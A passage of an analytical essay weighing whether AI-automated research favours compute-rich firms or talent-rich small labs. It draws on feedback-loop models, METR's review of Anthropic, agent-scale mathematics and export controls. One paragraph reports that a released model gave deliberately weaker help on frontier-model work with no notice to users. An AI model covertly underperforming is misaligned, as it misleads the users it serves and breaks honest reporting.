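In the research equation with σ = 0.5, the firm's hundredfold increase in compute gave it only 9% more research effort than the lab got from its tenfold increase, because both ran short of researchers. That shortage was the small lab's best protection, and it would disappear if AI systems did all the research. Compute would then supply both inputs, so effort would rise tenfold for the lab and a hundredfold for the firm, whatever the value of σ.

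### The feedback loop and its limits

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds a loop to the research equation. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better methods. Progress keeps accelerating, even with no growth in compute or staff, if

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1.

The economists set the return to research at 1. They base the last term on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and assume that better methods help as much as more compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

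The economists roughly estimate that the actual gain in output is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in output, which works out to 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The economists think even fourfold is an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

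A shortage of any of four inputs could weaken the loop:

- **Human labour.** If AI agents can't do some parts of research, such as judging which direction is promising, those parts hold up the rest.
- **Experiments.** Agents may propose more ideas than the company has chips to test.
- **Inference.** The agents need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.
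- **Data.** A better training method may achieve little without good material to learn from, though agents might help to produce it.

A firm with ten times the lab's money can buy ten times as much of the last three. The lab might match or beat the firm only in human labour.

The loop could also speed up progress briefly and then weaken. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that step's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, and any further gain has to come from the other step.

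### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli examines the limit on human labour more closely. In this model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. Capability improvements raise α. Efficiency improvements raise X, the amount of work that the company's inference compute can do, measured in human researchers. With a human staff of L, research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

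until α reaches X/(L + X), and L + X after that. Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Even with unlimited AI labour, capacity can't exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

The table applies the formula to the level reading. The lab and the firm each have 1 unit of staff. The lab's AI systems do as much work as 10 units of staff, and the firm's do as much as 100.

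| Share of tasks AI can do | Lab's research capacity | Firm's research capacity | Firm's advantage | Limit with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 1.3× | 5.9 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 33 | 3.3× | 62 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 6.2× | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 9.2× | 134,000 |

While people have to do half the tasks, having ten times as many automated researchers gives the firm only about 27% more research capacity than the lab. If the lab's staff were twice as productive as the firm's, the lab would have a capacity of 7.3, against the firm's 5.5. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same staff would raise the lab's capacity only to 12, against the firm's 68. So a small lab benefits most from good researchers now, and will benefit less as automation advances.

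The firm's advantage is larger if it keeps a better model for itself. If its private model could do 80% of the tasks and the best public model only 50%, the firm would have 7.6 times the lab's capacity.

Duplicated work reduces the firm's advantage. The speed of progress depends on R^λ, so with λ at 0.5, a 9.2-fold lead in capacity makes the firm only about three times as fast as the lab. Duplication could be severe among thousands of copies of one model, which may tend to have the same ideas.

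Tadepalli then asks when progress would accelerate indefinitely with fixed compute and staff. For this to happen, each doubling of cumulative research would have to at least double both the efficiency of AI labour and the limit that human-only tasks set. If efficiency rises by less, the company spreads a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. The AI researchers eventually have to wait for people if the limit rises by less.

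Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the first return, barely above the threshold of 1, and 3.45 for the second. Tadepalli based the second on how long skilled people took to complete 96 of METR's test tasks. Each time the length of task that AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the data are so weak.

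Whether the lab can keep up with the firm depends on which condition is tighter. By Tadepalli's formulas, if the human-only tasks are the tighter limit, research capacity eventually depends on the number of people and hardly at all on chips, so a lab with as many researchers as the firm could keep up. If efficiency is the tighter limit, capacity eventually grows in proportion to compute. The firm would then complete each stage of progress in a tenth of the lab's time if no work is duplicated, or in about a third if duplication lowers λ to 0.5. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, which favours the firm. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether all these researchers would have enough to test their ideas.

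### Do experiments set a speed limit?

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a company with unlimited AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments. If compute and labour have equal weights, the research equation limits its speed to

2^(σ/(1−σ))

times the present rate. That is 2 times at σ = 0.5, about 6 times at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83 and over 1,000 times at 0.91. Economists' estimates for other industries imply limits between about 2 and 100. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, which would put σ above 0.83.

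One reason is that the economic studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Another is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given ability. A third is that AI researchers need only one approach that works. If large experiments take too much compute, they can design smaller ones, collect better data or build better tools around existing models.

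Running experiments with less compute doesn't help if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whether they do is the unresolved question about x in Whitfill and Wu's work.

Davidson accepts that some experiments have to be run in sequence, which would also slow research, but doubts that this sets a low limit on its speed. If it did, other sciences should have reached a point where more effort was useless, which has never happened.

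One reader of the essay objected that good research judgement comes from experience. A model can learn from old papers what used to be promising, but this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves. Davidson answered that AI systems can pool their experience. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might take part in 10, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000. The reader pointed out that people in the same lab also learn from each other, though less completely.

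Davidson's answer implies that a small lab could lose the advantage it gets from its researchers' judgement. If judgement comes from experiments, a firm that runs ten times as many can train its AI systems on ten times as much experience. The lab would keep its advantage only if its researchers know something that the firm's AI systems can't learn from those experiments.

Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that AI researchers could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, despite the limits on compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same gain would take more than ten years.

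### How much AI speeds up research now

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying benchmark scores of released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

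The result depends on the choice of models and method. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that the public models alone could fit the old rate of progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos.

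METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024 also had other causes, since AI agents did little research then.

Anthropic's employees put AI's benefit far above METR's figure. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be right if experiments are scarce. With equal weights and fixed compute, 12 times as much labour makes research only 1.85 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 3.5 times as fast at σ = 1.

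But the employees may be wrong. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. In a separate article on surveys, METR (2026) reports that people have overestimated how much time AI saves on their tasks by 40 percentage points on average. Experiments can instead underestimate AI's effect. When METR (2026) tried to measure developers' productivity with and without AI, 30% to 50% of them withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helps most.

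The polls also show a rapid increase, since staff had reported about half as large a gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Doubling research effort would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher on the index. But a company's research effort less than doubles when its staff work twice as fast with the same chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organization. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had grown a lot too.

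Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports several direct comparisons between its models and people:

| Task | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Make the training code for a small model run faster | about 52× faster | 4× faster, in four to eight hours |
| Find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one | closed 97% of the performance gap, in 800 agent-hours | closed 23%, two researchers in about a week |
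| Choose the next step where a researcher had taken a detour | better than the person in 64% of 129 cases | – |
| Choose the next step where a researcher had chosen well | better than the person in about 20% of 127 cases | – |

The first two results are impressive, but in both cases people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer. The methods from the supervision project also didn't transfer cleanly to production models. The last two rows are closer to what a small lab hopes to be good at. AI can often improve on a researcher's bad decision but rarely on a good one, so the best researchers still seem to add something. These decisions were about the next step in a project, which is much easier to choose than the project itself.

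Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because ideas as large as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents can already do much of the work that advances AI. But the company has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. At Anthropic, at least, a shortage of ideas doesn't seem to be the main problem, although the company doesn't say how many of its staff's ideas are good.

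METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a post quoted by ETV Bharat that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap. The best ways of using AI for research may therefore spread more slowly than the models.

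### What a small lab can rent

A well-funded small lab can easily pay for AI to do research. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. At those rates, a lab with 50 researchers would spend about $7.5 million or $87.5 million over 250 working days. Both sums are small compared with the $8 billion Safe Superintelligence has raised. Anthropic's supervision project used only about $18,000 of compute.

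Access to the best models is a larger problem. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models. The restricted work included pretraining pipelines and infrastructure for distributed training, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the model would still answer such requests, but less effectively and with no notice to the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it kept the restriction but decided to make it visible.

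A lab can run an open-weight model instead if it has the chips. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the public frontier. The firm's own researchers may be using stronger models than the public can use, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. If the gain in productivity has doubled within a few months, being several months behind could halve what the lab gets from each hour of human work.

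### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

Mathematics provides the clearest example of scale applied to a problem that needs ideas. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The proof, which a computer checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

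The origin of the main idea is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents developed an idea that people already had. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger result that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). They also relied heavily on AI, but their success suggests that two people with a good approach can compete with a much larger search.

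Even if the agents found everything themselves, a company couldn't necessarily repeat this in AI research. A proof checker can check a proof with little compute, so if 9,999 agents fail and one succeeds, the company has its proof and has lost only the money spent running the others. But an idea for training a better model usually has to be tested in an experiment, and a good result in a small model may not hold in a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making inference faster, and less with new model designs.

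The cost of testing proposals depends on the size of each test. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million, so testing 10,000 proposals at that scale would cost $22 billion, almost half of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026. At 10^19 FLOP, about what the experiments behind the transformer needed, each test would cost about $22, and all 10,000 would cost about $220,000.

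When each test takes a lot of compute, it helps to choose tests well. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 works and the firm can test 1,000 of them, picked at random. It has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The lab can test only 100, which gives it a chance of about 10% if it also picks at random. If its researchers can pick out proposals that are ten times as likely to work, its chance rises to 63%. Better judgement can therefore make up for a tenfold gap in experiments, but only if the firm's AI systems don't have equally good judgement.

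When tests take little compute, judgement matters less and the number of proposals matters more. That is a problem for a lab like Sutskever's, which hopes to find a method whose benefits would be obvious in a small model. If such a method exists, a firm's agents could try thousands of candidates for it with little compute. They would still have to think of the right one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers it plausible that agents will be good at improving benchmark scores but much worse at finding ways for models to learn efficiently in new environments. It also considers it possible that agents built to improve benchmark scores will come across such a method along the way.

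## Tests that would tell the two hypotheses apart

If AI agents found a better way for models to learn, both sides could claim the result, because it would be a new idea that came from a company with strong models and a lot of chips. Evidence can settle the dispute only where the two hypotheses predict different outcomes. The table lists four things researchers could measure.

| Measurement | If ideas are the bottleneck | If compute is the bottleneck |
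|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency if compute growth halves | stays near threefold | falls to about 1.7-fold |
| Origin of major new methods | the same few researchers, wherever they work | the labs with the most compute, even after their best researchers leave |
| Lag of compute-poor labs when the compute gap widens | grows because their final training runs are smaller | grows about twice as much, because their methods fall behind too |
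| Return on hiring compared with buying chips | twice as many good researchers help far more than twice the research compute | twice the research compute helps far more |

The numbers are calculated assuming that methods now become three times as efficient each year and that the return to research is 1. Halving compute growth means that compute takes twice as long to double, so a fivefold yearly increase becomes a 2.2-fold one.

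Overall progress would slow under both hypotheses, because final training runs would grow more slowly. Effective compute would grow 6.7-fold a year if ideas are the bottleneck and 3.9-fold if compute is, instead of 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would be 30% slower in the first case and 50% slower in the second. A slowdown in AI after a slowdown in spending would therefore be weak evidence for either hypothesis unless researchers could also measure efficiency.

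### Inputs that grew together

The historical record fits both hypotheses. In the appendix to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill report that each year after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while training methods became about three times as efficient. A return to research of 0.85 would produce this efficiency gain if research compute were the only input that mattered, and a return of 1.3 would produce it if researchers were. But if OpenAI stopped buying chips and kept hiring, efficiency would eventually stop growing exponentially under the compute-only hypothesis and continue growing as before under the researchers-only one.

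*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem. Gains that researchers attribute to better software may have come from more compute, or required it. Rich labs also attract good researchers, so comparisons between labs mix the effects of compute and talent. Comparisons over time include the effects of everything else that changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that much of the variation in their data comes from companies increasing their training compute each year.

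Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether advances come mainly from compute-rich labs or repeatedly from the same researchers. Researchers who change employers help to separate the two explanations. Sutskever, Murati, Silver and LeCun all left large labs to found start-ups. If they keep making important discoveries over the next few years with much less compute, that would favour the scientific-bottleneck hypothesis. But researchers choose when to leave, and may take with them an idea they developed on their former employer's chips.

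### The compute slowdown forecast

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025) makes the most specific prediction on the industrial side. Because it treats research compute as the only input to better methods, and because time horizons and OpenAI's compute had both grown at steady rates, it derives

growth in time horizon = c × growth in research and training compute,

where c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's past.

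The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. The delays would also be longer if time horizons rise less steeply with compute in larger models, for which there is weak evidence.

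In this model, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by 50%. If researchers are added as a second input and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the drop is about 45%. The calculation seems to give researchers the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute, but correcting this would change the drop by only about five percentage points. If hiring slowed along with compute, the drop would again be 50%. The version with researchers sets σ at 1, so it doesn't cover a lab that already has enough compute to test its ideas. The drop for such a lab would be closer to 30%.

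Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a rate of about 11-fold every two years. If compute growth halves, the forecast implies only 3.3-fold growth over two years, while a pure shortage of ideas implies about 5.3-fold. Continued 11-fold growth would be strong evidence against the forecast. Growth near 5-fold would be evidence against it only if METR could measure long time horizons accurately enough to tell 5-fold growth from 3-fold.

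The forecast would also be wrong if progress accelerated without faster growth in compute. METR's review of Anthropic comes close to showing this, but it ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and the forecast depends on research compute as well. The forecast is harder to refute because it explicitly excludes the possibility that AI researchers could sustain an acceleration without more chips. Its defenders could attribute any unexpected acceleration to that possibility.

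### Random budgets for research teams

A randomised trial would separate the effect of compute from that of talent, because good researchers could not choose the larger budgets. Whitfill and Wu plan to run such trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that labs give teams random amounts of both labour and experimental compute, but warns that this is expensive.

A company could form 30 teams of equal size and randomly assign ten of them 10 H100s each, ten of them 100 each and the last ten 1,000 each. After six months, an independent group would measure the efficiency multiplier of each team's best method in the same larger model. If ideas are the bottleneck, teams with 1,000 chips should do barely better than teams with 100. If compute is the bottleneck, results should keep improving as teams get more chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $97 million.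 No university could afford that, but it is only 0.2% of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026.

The test needs compute budgets that differ a hundredfold, because the effects of a smaller difference would be hard to tell apart. If compute and researchers have equal weights in the research equation and start in balance, doubling compute raises research effort by 33% when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, by 41% when it is 1, and by 50% when the inputs are perfect substitutes. Differences between teams could easily hide such small gaps. With a hundred times more compute, research effort grows about twofold at σ = 0.5 and about fiftyfold with perfect substitutes.

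The main flaw is that such a trial would mostly measure ordinary improvements. If each team had a 1% chance of discovering something like the transformer, the chance that at least one of the 30 teams would do so is only 26%. The trial could show that compute limits routine research and still miss the rare discovery that Sutskever is looking for. Teams at one company also talk to each other, so a method found by a team with 1,000 chips might soon help a team with 10.

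A survey would cost almost nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose a lab has ten times more compute than would be in balance with its staff, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is 0.5. Doubling the staff would then raise research effort by 83%, while doubling the compute would raise it by only 5%. Managers might notice a difference that large, but their answers would still be guesses about changes they had not tried.

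Using AI systems as the researchers makes real experiments much cheaper. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, and points out that AI-only runs add little cost once a human baseline exists. No company seems to have published a trial that assigns compute budgets at random, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes fairly close. It gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models the same eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100.

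Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to match the best human expert's score on each task. The experts needed about 7% of the compute that OpenAI's o1 used, so at this scale their better judgement was worth about 14 times more compute. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt. Better judgement can therefore make up for a tenfold gap in compute, at least on small problems. But a large firm can now run models with better judgement than these experts had, so it may not need to hire them.

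Better researchers also made use of their compute for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Thinking longer between experiments also seemed to save compute. A version of Claude Opus 5.0 that did so was 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks may have left little room for invention. Forty hours on an H100 provide roughly 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of a frontier training run, and participants could quickly test how well each attempt had done. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks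 the drop was not statistically significant.

Everyone in the study had the same budget, so it measures the value of judgement but not of more compute. Randomly assigning AI models budgets of 4, 40 or 400 hours would help measure the latter. Six attempts per task at each budget would cost about $53,000 in chip time at the study's prices, plus the cost of running the models. Some attempts would also need several chips at once to test whether a larger cluster helps, because a longer run on one chip gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results.

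### Scaling experiments with larger models

The experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs used models of at most 29 million parameters. Researchers could run a larger version by training models with and without each of ten published improvements at 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. Before each increase in size, they would publish a prediction based on the smaller runs. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $22,000, so testing 20 choices of settings for each model at that size would cost about $9 million.

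If the small runs correctly predicted which methods would work at larger scale and how much compute they would save, a lab with few chips could develop methods for much larger models, which would favour the scientific-bottleneck hypothesis. If many promising methods failed at larger scale, or if their efficiency multipliers changed unpredictably with scale, a lab would need large experiments to find out which methods work, as the industrial hypothesis implies. A multiplier that grew predictably with scale would be a mixed result, because the small lab could find the method but the large firm would gain more from using it.

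*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also recommends estimating efficiency at several scales. According to the paper, existing experiments suggest efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Larger runs could check this difference.

This test would have the same weakness as Barnett's list, because it would cover only published successes. Ho and Whitfill also point out that testing a method at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run. The few organizations that can run such tests have little reason to publish the results.

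### Export controls as a natural experiment

Governments sometimes impose limits on labs' compute. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Researchers can compare Chinese and American labs before and after each change. If compute is the bottleneck, the Chinese labs' methods should improve more slowly and their models should fall further behind.

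Barnett expects Chinese hardware to be sufficient for further discoveries because most of the improvements on his list needed so little compute. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. The compute slowdown forecast implies that export controls are likely to slow it, since the forecast treats progress in methods as proportional to growth in research compute.

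So far, the evidence fits Barnett's view somewhat better. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the chip restrictions have not stopped Chinese labs from building highly competitive models, though they may make it harder to serve those models to many users. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after the 2022 controls, for example by compressing models. It also finds that, around major US policy changes, Chinese developers began copying open language-model projects to work on them much more often, while the rate among American developers hardly changed. The study shows what people worked on, but not how much compute they saved.

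The expected effect of export controls is small compared with the normal variation in how far Chinese labs lag behind the leaders. Suppose a control halves the Chinese labs' compute while the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If ideas are the bottleneck, the Chinese labs fall about three months further behind because their training runs are smaller. If compute is the bottleneck, they fall about six months further behind, because their methods also eventually become half as efficient as they would have been. Epoch AI finds that the lag has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, which could easily hide a three-month difference. Distilling American models could also hide a slowdown in Chinese research.

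It isn't even clear how much compute the controls removed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of Chinese open-weight models that found numerical patterns suggesting developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

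The United States has also changed its rules repeatedly, and China has imposed its own limits. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), President Trump decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but China restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them.

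A US rule released on November 16, 2026, which was due to take effect on November 19, may provide a better test. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (about 760 H100s). Chinese labs can therefore still rent enough chips abroad for small experiments, but not for a large training run.

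If ideas are the bottleneck, Chinese labs that rely on foreign data centers should keep discovering new methods at about the same rate, even if their largest models suffer. If large experiments are essential, their discoveries should slow too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express, but he did not distinguish between research and products. Chinese labs can also use chips at home, so researchers would need to know how much computing power each lab had been renting abroad.

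### What companies could disclose

Much of the uncertainty would disappear if companies published how they use their research budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for data on yearly spending on researchers, experiments and the inference compute that AI agents use for research, on which it found no public data. It also calls for data on the training compute of recent models. With these figures, economists could calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs, without having to guess the amount of research compute as Whitfill and Wu did.

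The budgets would also show whether companies expect to gain more from hiring or from buying chips. If a company gets the most research it can for its money, 1% more of an input raises research effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. For example, if two thirds of the budget goes to compute, 1% more compute adds about 0.67% to research effort and 1% more staff about 0.33%. A large and growing share for researchers would be evidence for the scientific bottleneck, provided that σ is below 1, while a large share for compute would be evidence for the industrial one.

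This test is flawed because spending reflects a company's beliefs, which may be wrong. A company convinced by the scaling hypothesis will spend heavily on chips even if better researchers would help it more. Figures from start-ups that disagree, such as Safe Superintelligence, would therefore be as useful as OpenAI's, because economists could compare what each kind of company discovers for the money it spends.
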